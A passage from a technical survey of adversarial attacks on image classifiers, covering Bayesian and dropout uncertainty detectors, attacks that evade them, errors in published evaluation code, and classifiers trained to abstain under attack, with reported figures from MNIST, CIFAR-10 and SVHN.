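The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. Gal and Smith's formula splits it into the epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is the model's estimate of the noise in the data. If one sampled network gives "cat" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and the total uncertainty is one bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Only the epistemic part comes from disagreement between the networks,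 so it seems the natural measure for detecting images unlike the training data.

A simpler measure is the variation ratio, the share of runs that do not output the most common class. If 70 of 100 runs output "cat", the variation ratio is 0.3.

### The hopeful results

Feinman and co-authors proposed a dropout detector in 2017. It runs an image through the network many times and calculates

U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

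where F(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the entries. This equals the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, so it is zero when every run gives the same answer. The detector rejects the image when U exceeds a threshold. With two classes, a threshold of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of ten percentage points between runs.

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested four Bayesian methods, including dropout, on MNIST. They attacked each with the fast gradient sign method, using 100 sampled networks to estimate the gradient. The Bayesian networks were not robust, and their accuracy fell quickly as the allowed perturbation grew. However, total uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and the variation ratio all rose. Random noise had a similar effect on uncertainty.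 Rawat and colleagues concluded that the networks treat attacked digits as lying away from the training data, and that uncertainty could be used to detect them.

They did not set a threshold or report how many attacks it would catch. In one of their own tests, probabilistic backpropagation, one of the four methods, was very confident about meaningless images that matched real digits only in their pixel means and variances.

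Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that epistemic uncertainty could help detect a stronger attack, projected gradient descent with ten steps, on photographs of cats and dogs. They used dropout in ResNet-50, a much larger network than those in the MNIST experiments.

Both studies used attacks designed only to cause a wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the detector would also try to keep the sampled networks in agreement.

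### Breaking the dropout detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained parameters.

Their basic attack picks a wrong class and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

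minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance from the original image. The second, ℓ, measures how far the chosen class's raw score is below the highest raw score among the other classes. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

The dropout detector did well at first. With 30 runs per image and a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of adversarial images from two weak attacks on MNIST while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean digits. When an attacker unaware of the detector used the stronger attack above, it caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

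Carlini and Wagner then aimed an attack at the detector. They treated "detected" as an extra class, whose score is highest whenever U is above the threshold, and searched for a change that produced a wrong class other than "detected". This method had worked against earlier detectors, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the attacks. That figure overstated how well the detector resists attacks aimed at it, because the attack had a technical fault. U depends on the probabilities after softmax, which vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c kept the two terms in balance and the search rarely made progress.

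Their second attempt did not calculate U. They fixed the random choice of units several times, which gave several ordinary networks, and searched for a change that made all of them predict the same wrong class. If enough of these networks predict that class, networks from other random choices will probably do the same, and U will be small. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The detector did force the attacker to make larger changes. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distances were:

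| Defence | Average change needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Extra class for attacked images | 2.26 |
| Separate network that detects attacks | 2.31 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 |
| Density of internal features | 3.81 |

A change of 3.68 is as large as altering every pixel by about 13% of its range, and people begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 the change grew about fivefold, to 1.1, but this is only about 5/255 per pixel value when spread evenly, and Carlini and Wagner judged it entirely imperceptible.

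The fivefold increase plausibly arose because an attack must work whichever units dropout switches off, which makes it resemble an attack on a network whose parameters the attacker doesn't know. On CIFAR-10, attacks that carry over to another network need about four times the distortion of attacks that don't. The detector had made attacking with full knowledge of the network nearly as hard as attacking without it. Attacks made without the trained parameters still transferred 90% of the time on MNIST, and 98% of the time with 15% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken, and the most promising direction for further work.

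### Doctored images that look typical

Feinman and co-authors proposed a second detector, which scores how typical an image is of its predicted class. It compares the network's internal features for the image with those of training images in that class, and rejects the image if few of them are close. This would work if attacked images were atypical of the class they imitate. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of the attacked images had a higher typicality score than the originals, even though the attacker had not tried to evade the detector. A threshold on that score would therefore reject the real photographs first.

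On MNIST, the same detector caught attacks from attackers who didn't know about it, and evading it required a larger change to the image than evading any other defence in the table. Carlini and Wagner suggest that it acts like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which was already known to resist attacks on handwritten digits. The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested works on a similar principle.

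Another of the ten detectors relied on a statistical difference between clean and attacked MNIST digits, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the pixels at the image border. These pixels are almost always exactly zero in clean digits and slightly above zero in attacked ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border pixels unchanged. Much of the early evidence for Bayesian detection also comes from MNIST, so it may not carry over to photographs either.

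### High confidence and low uncertainty together

One could still hope that confidence and Bayesian uncertainty check each other, so that an attacker who raised the first would disturb the second. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, tested this by looking for the smallest change δ to an input x that met two conditions:

- the model's confidence in the wrong class is above 95%;
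- its uncertainty is no higher for x + δ than for x.

They ran the search on a Gaussian process classifier, a model that puts a probability distribution over functions instead of over a network's parameters. Its uncertainty changes more smoothly than a Bayesian neural network's, which makes the search easier. The tasks had two classes each: spam against ordinary email, two pairs of digits, and two pairs of items from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

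The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence was often just below the target, at about 94.8%. Keeping the uncertainty down required very little extra change to the inputs. When Grosse and colleagues added this second condition, the average change rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for threes and eights and stayed at 0.053 for ones and nines.

They then gave the same new inputs to Bayesian neural networks. When ordinary attacks transferred from a non-Bayesian network caused errors, uncertainty was generally higher, as the earlier studies had found. But the Bayesian networks misclassified many of these new inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty. Although the tasks were small and the Gaussian process was tuned on only 750 examples, the experiment shows that an attacker can evade checks on both confidence and uncertainty without access to the Bayesian network.

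A later detector shows that randomness inside the network can still provide useful but fragile information. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) ran each image through a Bayesian network several times and recorded its hidden-layer values. They measured how far the distribution of these values was from the distribution for training images of the predicted class, and trained a simple classifier to reject images with large distances.

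They noticed that projected gradient descent left an unusually wide spread of values in the hidden layers. They therefore built an attack that also penalized large gaps between the final class scores, to reduce that spread. The detection rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Clean images wrongly rejected | Ordinary attack detected | Attack aimed at the detector detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.3% | 0.2% |
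| 5% | 88.1% | 32.1% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 60.6% |

Li and colleagues describe the result as "not bad". The detector's overall score gives some support for this, with a 0.893 probability of ranking a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the rate at which Carlini and Wagner had recommended reporting detection, it caught only about 0.2% of attacks, whereas rejecting images at random would catch 1%. The detector did better on MNIST, where it caught 51.9% of the aimed attacks at the same false-alarm rate. The attack affected the detector only indirectly, by narrowing the gaps between scores, so a search that used the detector's own distances might work better.

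### The argument from vanishing gradients

Carbone, Bortolussi and co-authors argued that Bayesian networks can do more than detect adversarial examples, because averaging over the posterior makes the classifier itself robust without rejecting any inputs. They published a first version of this theory in 2020. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proved its central conjecture.

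The border pixels of MNIST give a simple example. Suppose a certain pixel is zero in every training image, and a network's score contains the term a × (value of that pixel). The term is always zero in training, so the training data don't constrain a. If the prior is symmetric, the posterior gives slopes a and −a the same probability. Brightening the pixel can easily fool one of these networks, but it raises the score in half of them and lowers it in the other half. The gradient for that pixel therefore averages to zero over the posterior, so a gradient attack cannot use it.

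The general argument replaces the unused pixel with every direction that leads away from the data. If a network fits its data perfectly, the loss is zero everywhere on the surface where the data lie, so any gradient must point off that surface. For each network that fits, Bortolussi and colleagues show, there is another with the same fit and the opposite gradient off the surface. The cancellation is exact under these assumptions:

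- the network is infinitely wide, which makes it equivalent to a Gaussian process;
- the data lie on a flat surface, such as a line or a plane in a larger space;
- the prediction averages over the true posterior, not an approximation.

A perfect fit over the whole surface also requires unlimited data. The paper acknowledges most of the gaps between this limit and a real network, and it tests how quickly the cancellation sets in on a simple problem with two inputs and all the data on one line. In a network with 512 hidden units, the average gradient off the line was 0.013 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.123 with ordinary training. The first is much smaller, but the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so even a tiny gradient can give the attacker a damaging direction.

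The theorem also doesn't guarantee robustness, because it covers only points on the surface, where the average gradient has no component pointing off the surface. An attack that starts from a random point near the image is already off the surface, where that component need not be zero.

On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, Bortolussi and colleagues report that projected gradient descent failed on 86.4% of digits when the network was trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% with variational inference and 33.4% with ordinary training. The Bayesian networks also resisted an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model. These results fit the theory, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the posterior better than variational inference and was more robust, but they depend on the attacks being strong enough.

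### Errors in the code

Feng and colleagues examined the published code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness. They do not dispute the vanishing-gradient theory in its infinite limit, but they argue that it doesn't explain the experimental results. When they corrected the attacks on MNIST networks from the work of Carbone, Bortolussi and co-authors, robust accuracy collapsed:

| Approximation | Attack | Reported | After correction |
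|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Projected gradient descent | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | Projected gradient descent | 93.8% | 0.07% |

In the reported figures, projected gradient descent, which takes many steps, did slightly less damage than a single-step attack. This was already a warning sign, because it usually means that something is obstructing the search for adversarial examples.

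Feng and colleagues found three faults. The first was applying softmax twice. Bayesian networks average probabilities, so their output has already been through softmax, but standard attack software is designed for raw scores and applies softmax again. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a confidence of 100% into about 23%. This flattens the prediction that the attack works from and weakens the attack.

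The networks' raw scores were also so large that the calculation overflowed and returned a gradient of exactly zero for many images. These zeros come from the limits of computer arithmetic, though they look like the cancellation that the theory predicts. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while they searched for attacks, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

The code also averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, when it should have taken the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. Rawat and colleagues had derived the difference in 2017. In the correct version, each network's gradient is weighted in proportion to the probability the network still gives the right class. If one network gives the right class 90% and another gives it 10%, the first gets nine times the weight. Simple averaging weights them equally, which wastes part of the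 attack on a network that is already fooled. The attack formula in Bortolussi and colleagues' paper also uses simple averaging, which is a reason to doubt their 86.4%, although the re-test checked the 97.0% figure and not that one. In their own experiments with smaller budgets, Feng and colleagues saw no marked advantage for Bayesian networks.

Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment had problems besides a double softmax. They compared clean, attacked and noisy photographs, and processed each group separately while the network's normalization layers were still in training mode. These layers adjust an image according to the other images in its batch, so the network's output could depend on which group an image came from. The code also clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they ran from 0 to 255. This erased most of the content and made the noisy images nearly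 identical. The model had very low epistemic uncertainty about them and accepted them, while it rejected clean and attacked photographs alike. Because the noisy images were supposed to be accepted, this made the detector look better than it was.

After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, rejecting the most uncertain photographs worked no better than rejecting photographs at random, even against the original attack. Epistemic uncertainty worked no better than total uncertainty. A stronger attack first fooled the network with dropout turned off, then lowered the network's uncertainty. This attack cut accuracy to 2%.

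A third claim, by Zhang and co-authors in 2021, was that a training penalty made Bayesian networks more robust. Their attack targeted a single randomly chosen network instead of the average, and its step size was at least 10,000 even though the whole budget was below 1. With a budget of 0.3, correcting the attack lowered robust accuracy from 3.6%, which was already little evidence of robustness, to 0.04%. With a budget of 0.16, a one-step attack had left 44% of digits correct, and the corrected attack left 24%.

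### The two-stage attack

Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks, using dropout, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and two kinds of variational inference. Without rejection, none was meaningfully more robust than an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent with perturbations of up to 8/255 reduced the Bayesian networks' accuracy to between 4.2% and 5.3%, and the ordinary network's to 4.7%.

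The attack used to test rejection has two stages. The first 40 steps push the averaged prediction away from the class it originally favoured. The next 40 start from the resulting image and lower the total uncertainty, while staying within the perturbation budget around the original image. Neither stage requires knowing the correct class.

Half the test images were clean and half were attacked. Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain 1% of images, then 2%, and so on up to 99%, and measured the accuracy on the remaining images each time. The mean of these results is the average selective accuracy. If every attack succeeds and the model classifies every clean image correctly, rejecting images at random gives 50%. Feng and colleagues put the worst possible score at 12.5%, for a model that rejects all the clean images first, and the best at 87.5%.

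Those two limits are based on accuracy changing in a straight line, which is only roughly true. When a perfect detector has rejected 25 of 100 images, 50 of the remaining 75 are classified correctly, so the accuracy is 67% rather than the 75% a straight line would give. The exact limits are closer to 15% and 85%, so a score of 17% or 20% is almost the worst possible.

| Data set | Approximation | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent | Two-stage attack |
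|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Variational inference | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational inference | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |

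The one-step column helps explain the hopeful results of 2017. A single step does not push the uncertainty of attacked images below that of clean ones, so rejecting uncertain images still removes many errors. The score is also high partly because some attacks failed.

Projected gradient descent caused most of the damage even though it ignored uncertainty, and the second stage often added little. This seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's result on CIFAR-10, where the dropout detector caught 95% of attacks that didn't take it into account. The likely reason is how far each attack goes. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that produced the wrong class, which tends to leave an image just across the boundary, where randomly altered networks disagree. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss as far as the budget allows, and a budget of 8/255 permits a larger overall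 change than the 1.1 that Carlini and Wagner needed to evade the detector. A detector that catches most minimal attacks can therefore still fail against attacks that go further.

In Feng and colleagues' table, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2% on MNIST, well above the 50% of random rejection, so its uncertainty still carried some information about which digits the attacker had altered. This result does not support their statement that all the methods failed and came close to the minimum score. On Fashion-MNIST the same method scored 41.3%, which is worse than random rejection but again better than the approximations that need less computation. One would expect this pattern if a more faithful posterior gives more useful uncertainty.

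This result is not a working defence. The 60.2% is an upper estimate, because a better attack could lower it, and the network had only about 100,000 parameters. Feng and colleagues could not run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a much larger network, and they leave open how a large network with an accurate posterior would behave.

### Making the model reject ordinary images first

Bayesian networks have a better record at recognizing images from outside their classes, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. Feng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could defeat this ability too. They mixed ordinary test images with an equal number of out-of-class images, and altered only the out-of-class images to lower the model's uncertainty about them. Every answer on an out-of-class image counts as wrong, because none of the classes fits.

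Projected gradient descent reduced average selective accuracy from between 75% and 84% to about 15%, the lowest possible score, for all three methods tested on CIFAR-10, where the foreign images were house numbers. At that score, the model was more certain about nearly all the altered house numbers than about the photographs it had learned to classify. A one-step attack on the same networks had little effect, with scores between 73% and 78%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was again the most robust, but its score of 47.2% on MNIST was still slightly worse than rejecting at random.

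The harm from the attack would depend on how a system chooses what to reject. The attacker does not alter the ordinary images, so their uncertainty stays the same. A system with a fixed threshold would accept as many of them as before, and the harm would come from the altered foreign images it now accepts too. But if a system always sends a fixed share of its inputs to a person, starting with the most uncertain, the ordinary images would fill the queue and the altered ones would go through unchecked.

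## Experiments that train classifiers to abstain under attack

The Bayesian and dropout networks in those experiments were trained only to classify, and researchers chose a rule for rejecting inputs afterwards. Other researchers have trained classifiers to abstain, or have combined a rejection rule with adversarial training. Most also designed attacks that take the rule into account, so their results give a better idea of how much abstention helps against an informed attacker. Unless stated otherwise, the perturbation budgets below limit the change to each pixel value.

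### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi start with an adversarially trained classifier and reject every input within a distance γ* of its decision boundary. They expect most ordinary images to lie well inside the region of their class, and most attacked images to lie just across the boundary. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a deep network, so their program attacks each image with perturbations no larger than γ* and rejects the image if the predicted class changes.

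They also proved how the choice of γ* trades one kind of error for another. Let F(d) be the share of clean images that the original classifier gets wrong or that lie within d of the boundary. Then

natural error = F(γ*)

adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ*)

An attack succeeds only if it takes an image more than γ* past the boundary. With a budget of ε, the attacker can manage this only if the image started within ε − γ* of the boundary, or was on the wrong side already. The results on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, were:

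| γ* | Clean images right | Clean images rejected | Clean images wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

These figures fit the formulas well. For example, the natural error at γ* = 8/255 is 50.3%, almost the same as the adversarial error at γ* = 0, and both should be about F(8/255).

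Robust accuracy with rejection can be estimated from the middle row of the table. The table does not give it directly, because the two kinds of error can occur on the same images. With a distance of half the budget, the margin rule is Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier. So if the program never missed a nearby change of class, every clean image answered correctly would count as a success, and robust accuracy with rejection would be 62.9%, compared with 49.1% for the original classifier. The program's gradient search can miss such changes, so 62.9% is an upper estimate.

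### Learning where to abstain

The margin rule needs an attack on every input, and it uses the same distance everywhere. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore also trained networks with an extra abstain class, a method they call Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL). The main part of its training loss is

−log p(right class, clean image) + λ × ℓ(attacked image)

where ℓ is small if the network gives a high probability to either the right class or the abstain class. They tried two versions:

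ℓ₁ = −log(p(right) + p(abstain))

ℓ₂ = (−log p(right)) × (−log p(abstain))

If the network gives an attacked image a 10% probability for the right class and 80% for abstaining, the loss is 2.3 under ordinary adversarial training, 0.11 under ℓ₁ and 0.51 under ℓ₂. A larger λ makes the network abstain more.

The program finds attacked images by maximizing the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score or the abstain score, whichever is higher. Networks trained against one version of this attack tended to be weak against another, so the training alternated between versions. The final test used six attacks, four based on projected gradient descent and two on DeepFool, which estimates the smallest change needed to cross a decision boundary. An image counted as an adversarial error if any of the six succeeded.

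On MNIST, CARL's adversarial error was less than half that of the margin rule at the same natural error. The gain on CIFAR-10 was much smaller. With ℓ₂ and λ = 1/2, the network classified 64.4% of clean images correctly, rejected 34.3%, and had an adversarial error of 28.2%, which is only slightly better than the margin rule at 4/255. The comparison slightly favors the margin rule, which was tested only against projected gradient descent.

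But the 28.2% is probably too low. No single attack broke more than 22.3% of the images, and the weakest broke 10.2%. The six attacks succeeded on such different images that a seventh would probably break some more.

Seven of the eight CIFAR-10 networks trained with CARL rejected at least 99.7% of images made of pure noise, although they weren't trained to do so. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, ordinary networks classified such images with very high confidence.

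### A cost for every rejection

An attacker can cause trouble just by making a classifier reject an input, and the adversarial error above does not count this. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) includes such rejections in its training objective. Its method, adversarial training with a rejection option, trains two functions, f and r, together for a problem with classes y = +1 and y = −1. The sign of f gives the class, and the classifier rejects when r is zero or negative. An error on an accepted input has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of c, which is below one half, as in Chow's rule. Training tries to minimize the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget, whether by an error or by a rejection.

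These costs jump from one value to another and so give no useful gradient. Kato and colleagues replace them with a smoother loss:

max( 1 + (a/2)(r − y·f), c(1 − b·r), 0 )

With a = b = 1 and c = 0.2, if the classifier is right by a small margin (y·f = 0.5), accepting the input with r = 1 gives a loss of 1.25, and rejecting it with r = −1 gives 0.4. If it is right by a large margin (y·f = 3), accepting gives zero and rejecting still gives 0.4. The loss is therefore lower when the classifier rejects answers that an attacker could easily overturn and keeps the rest.

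For linear models, Kato and colleagues calculate the worst attack exactly, as in the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. They also prove that the loss on new data will be close to the training loss, but their proof covers only linear models. They report that the method was also effective with neural networks on real data sets.

### Confidence that fades with distance

Adversarial training usually protects a network only against attacks no larger than those used in training. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suggest that this happens because the network is trained to be highly confident on attacked images. High confidence in one class cannot extend indefinitely in every direction from an image, because some directions lead to images of other classes, whereas a prediction spread evenly over the classes can extend much further. They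 therefore train the network to become less confident as the attack grows, and reject any input whose confidence falls below a threshold.

The usual training target gives the right class 100%. Their target for an attacked image is a mixture:

target = λ × (100% for the right class) + (1 − λ) × (equal shares for all classes)

λ = (1 − size of the change / ε)¹⁰

With ten classes, the target confidence in the right class is 100% for a clean image, 41% when the adversarial change is a tenth of the maximum allowed size, and 10% when it is half. Half of each training batch is clean, so the network still learns to be confident about clean images.

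This also avoids a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose 70% of images sit at one point with one label, and 30% sit exactly ε away with another. Attacked copies of each group land on the other group's point but keep their original label, which is wrong there. Stutz and colleagues show that adversarial training then produces a classifier that mislabels the smaller group, so its error rate is 30%. Their target gives both classes equal probability on the attacked copies, so only the clean labels determine the prediction at each point, and the error rate is zero.

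The attack in training looks for the highest confidence in any wrong class, because this is what gets an error past the threshold. For testing, Stutz and colleagues combined seven kinds of attack with up to 50 restarts, and kept the most confident result for each image. They set the threshold so that it rejected at most 1% of the clean images that the network had classified correctly, and applied the same rule to ordinary adversarial training. Their measure was the error rate among images for which the attacker could get some answer accepted. On CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN, it came to:

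| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, fading confidence | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, fading confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per pixel value, as in training | 62.7% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| 0.06 per pixel value | 93.7% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| Euclidean distance of 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| Changes that sum to 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% |
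| Free changes to a few pixels | 74.4% | 23.0% | 73.6% | 3.5% |
| Free changes to a three-pixel border | 78.7% | 66.1% | 33.6% | 3.7% |

The method was not trained on the attacks in the last five rows. It did much better than adversarial training on differently shaped attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it gave almost no protection against larger changes of the same shape. It was also more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, misclassifying 10.1% without a threshold, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training.

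### The fading-confidence method under later attacks

The gap between single and combined attack runs was already a reason to doubt these results. On SVHN, the strongest single run produced an error rate of 23.6% against the new method, compared with 39.1% for all runs combined. Against adversarial training, the corresponding rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the larger gap for their method as evidence that it is harder to break, but it could equally mean that their attacks did not reliably find errors that existed.

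*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) tested the method against a stronger set of attacks. On SVHN, the error rate with rejection was 54.7% at 8/255 and 94.5% at 16/255, compared with the 39.1% and 53.1% that Stutz and colleagues had reported at almost the same perturbation limits. Chen and colleagues count rejected clean images as errors, but this can explain only a small part of the increase. Their threshold also favoured the defence more, since it could reject 5% of the correctly classified clean images.

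Adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold had error rates of 53.9% and 88.2% in the same test, so the advantage on SVHN disappeared. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the new method was worse, with an error rate of 72.3% against 50.0% for adversarial training. It kept a large advantage only on MNIST, where its error rate at a budget of 0.4 was 24.5%, while adversarial training failed on every digit.

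Chen and colleagues did not repeat the tests with differently shaped attacks, so those results still rest on the original attacks, which had badly underestimated the errors on SVHN.

Another problem with the steep fade in confidence is that very small changes can make the network reject an image. On MNIST, the network rejected only 1.82% of clean digits, and its robust accuracy with rejection at 0.4 was 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the digits, Chen and colleagues could make it reject the image with a change of no more than 0.02. The network was trained to behave this way, since with a training budget of 0.3, the target confidence for a change of 0.02 is already down to 55%.

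### Pairing confidence with an estimate of being right

In 2022, Pang and co-authors proposed combining the ordinary confidence in the predicted class with the "true confidence", which is the probability that the network gives to the right class. Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" with 80% confidence. The true confidence is also 80% if the picture shows a cat, but at most 20% if it shows a dog, because the probabilities add up to 100%. Whenever the confidence is above 50%, the true confidence is above 50% for a right answer and below 50% for a wrong one, so a classifier that required both to exceed 50% would never accept an error.

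The true confidence can't be computed when an image arrives, because nobody knows the right class. Pang and co-authors therefore trained the network to estimate it with a "rectified confidence", and combined this with adversarial training. The true confidence gives perfect separation, but the estimate may not, and an attacker can also try to manipulate the estimate.

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the method had a robust accuracy with rejection of 48.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 50.0% for ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold. The method also scored slightly lower than this simpler one on SVHN and MNIST.

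### A rejection cost that depends on the change

Most earlier work treats the rejection of an attacked image as free, however little the attacker has changed it. ATRO is an exception, but its cost c is the same for tiny and large changes. Chen and colleagues argue that a classifier should usually answer correctly after a tiny change, so rejecting such an image should cost almost as much as an error. After a large change, rejection may be the best available outcome. One of their cost functions is

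cost of rejection = (1 − size of the change / ε)ᵗ

With a budget of 8/255 and t = 2, the penalty for rejecting an image is 0.56 after a change of 2/255 and 0.06 after a change of 6/255. With t = 4, the penalties are 0.32 and 0.004. Another version sets the penalty at 1 for changes up to a small fraction of the budget and at zero for larger changes. The loss for an image is 1 if the attacker can get a wrong answer accepted, and otherwise the highest rejection penalty the attacker can force. If the fraction is zero, only rejecting a clean image is penalized, and robust accuracy with rejection equals 100% minus the average loss.

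Chen and colleagues' own method, consistent prediction-based rejection, can work with any base classifier. It runs a short gradient attack on the incoming image and rejects the image if the attack changes the predicted class. This is Laidlaw and Feizi's margin rule with a smaller distance, about 1.4/255 on CIFAR-10 instead of 4/255 or 8/255. Chen and colleagues chose the distance so that the rule would reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images.

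The smaller distance protects against unnecessary rejections. Suppose an image is 6.6/255 from the boundary. After any change below 5.2/255, it is still more than 1.4/255 from the boundary, so the classifier answers correctly. A larger change may lead to rejection, but a change of 8/255 moves the image at most 1.4/255 past the boundary, where the classifier still rejects it. The rule therefore lets a classifier that resists changes of 6.6/255 avoid accepted errors up to 8/255, as long as the short attack never misses a nearby change of class.

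Chen and colleagues designed separate attacks for the two ways of causing a loss. To force a rejection, the attacker looks for a small change that lowers the classifier's confidence. To get an error accepted, he looks for an image to which the classifier gives a wrong class with high probability, and checks that the class stays the same at the point where the rule's own short attack would end. That short attack has no simple gradient, so they used an approximate one. They applied many attacks to each of 1,000 images and counted any success. Robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 was:

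| Method | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| Fading confidence (Stutz and co-authors) | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Rectified confidence (Pang and co-authors) | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Abstain class (Sheikholeslami and co-authors) | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| Adversarial training, consistency rule | 56.7% | 17.1% |
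| TRADES, consistency rule | 57.1% | 21.9% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's predictions for clean and attacked versions of an image. All the networks were trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Chen and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 loss at least 7.3% lower than that of earlier methods. This figure is a relative reduction from the least favourable case, a budget of 16/255 with t = 2, where the loss fell from 0.849 to 0.787. At 8/255 the reduction was at least 12.8%. The consistency rule improves on earlier methods, but at 16/255 the attacker still succeeded on nearly four images in five.

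The choice of cost function made little difference to the consistency rule. At 8/255, its loss with TRADES stayed between 0.429 and 0.438 for all five functions tested. The fading-confidence method's loss rose from 0.723, when rejecting attacked images carried no penalty, to between 0.969 and 1 with the other four functions. The consistency rule did worse than the confidence threshold in only one case, on MNIST at 0.3 with t = 2, where the losses with TRADES were 0.130 and 0.075. In that case the rule used a distance of 0.1, a third of the budget, so it rejected many images after moderate changes that a classifier could have handled.

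### Robust accuracy and the ranking of uncertain inputs

A classifier can become harder to fool but worse at identifying which answers to withhold. In July 2026, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt tested for this in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* by comparing six existing adversarial training methods under the same conditions. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two network designs, four ways of varying the training images and three random seeds. The main attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

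Their main measure, called AUGRC, starts from the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. It averages this share over every possible coverage, from rejecting everything to rejecting nothing, so lower is better. It depends on both the number of errors and how well the uncertainty score ranks them:

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − A)

Here e is the error rate without rejection, and A is the probability that a random error has a higher uncertainty than a random correct answer. A is 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for a random one. If a classifier is wrong on half of the inputs, its AUGRC is 12.5% with a perfect ranking and 25% with a random one.

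Because AUGRC mixes the two, a method with fewer errors can have a better score despite a worse ranking. The results for the larger network on CIFAR-10, with the simplest variation of training images, show this:

| Method | Robust accuracy | A, clean images | A, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (AT) | 51.6% | 86.8% | 97.5% | 12.3% |
| AT-AWP | 53.6% | 85.1% | 96.6% | 11.6% |
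| TRADES | 52.9% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 12.8% |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 81.0% | 93.9% | 11.3% |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 81.4% | 93.2% | 11.3% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 80.1% | 93.2% | 14.0% |
| EV-AT (their own method) | 55.4% | 85.7% | 97.0% | 10.7% |

AWP also perturbs the network's parameters during training. IKL-AT uses a different measure of the gap between predictions on clean and attacked inputs, and TRADES-EMFF combines evidence from several sets of features.

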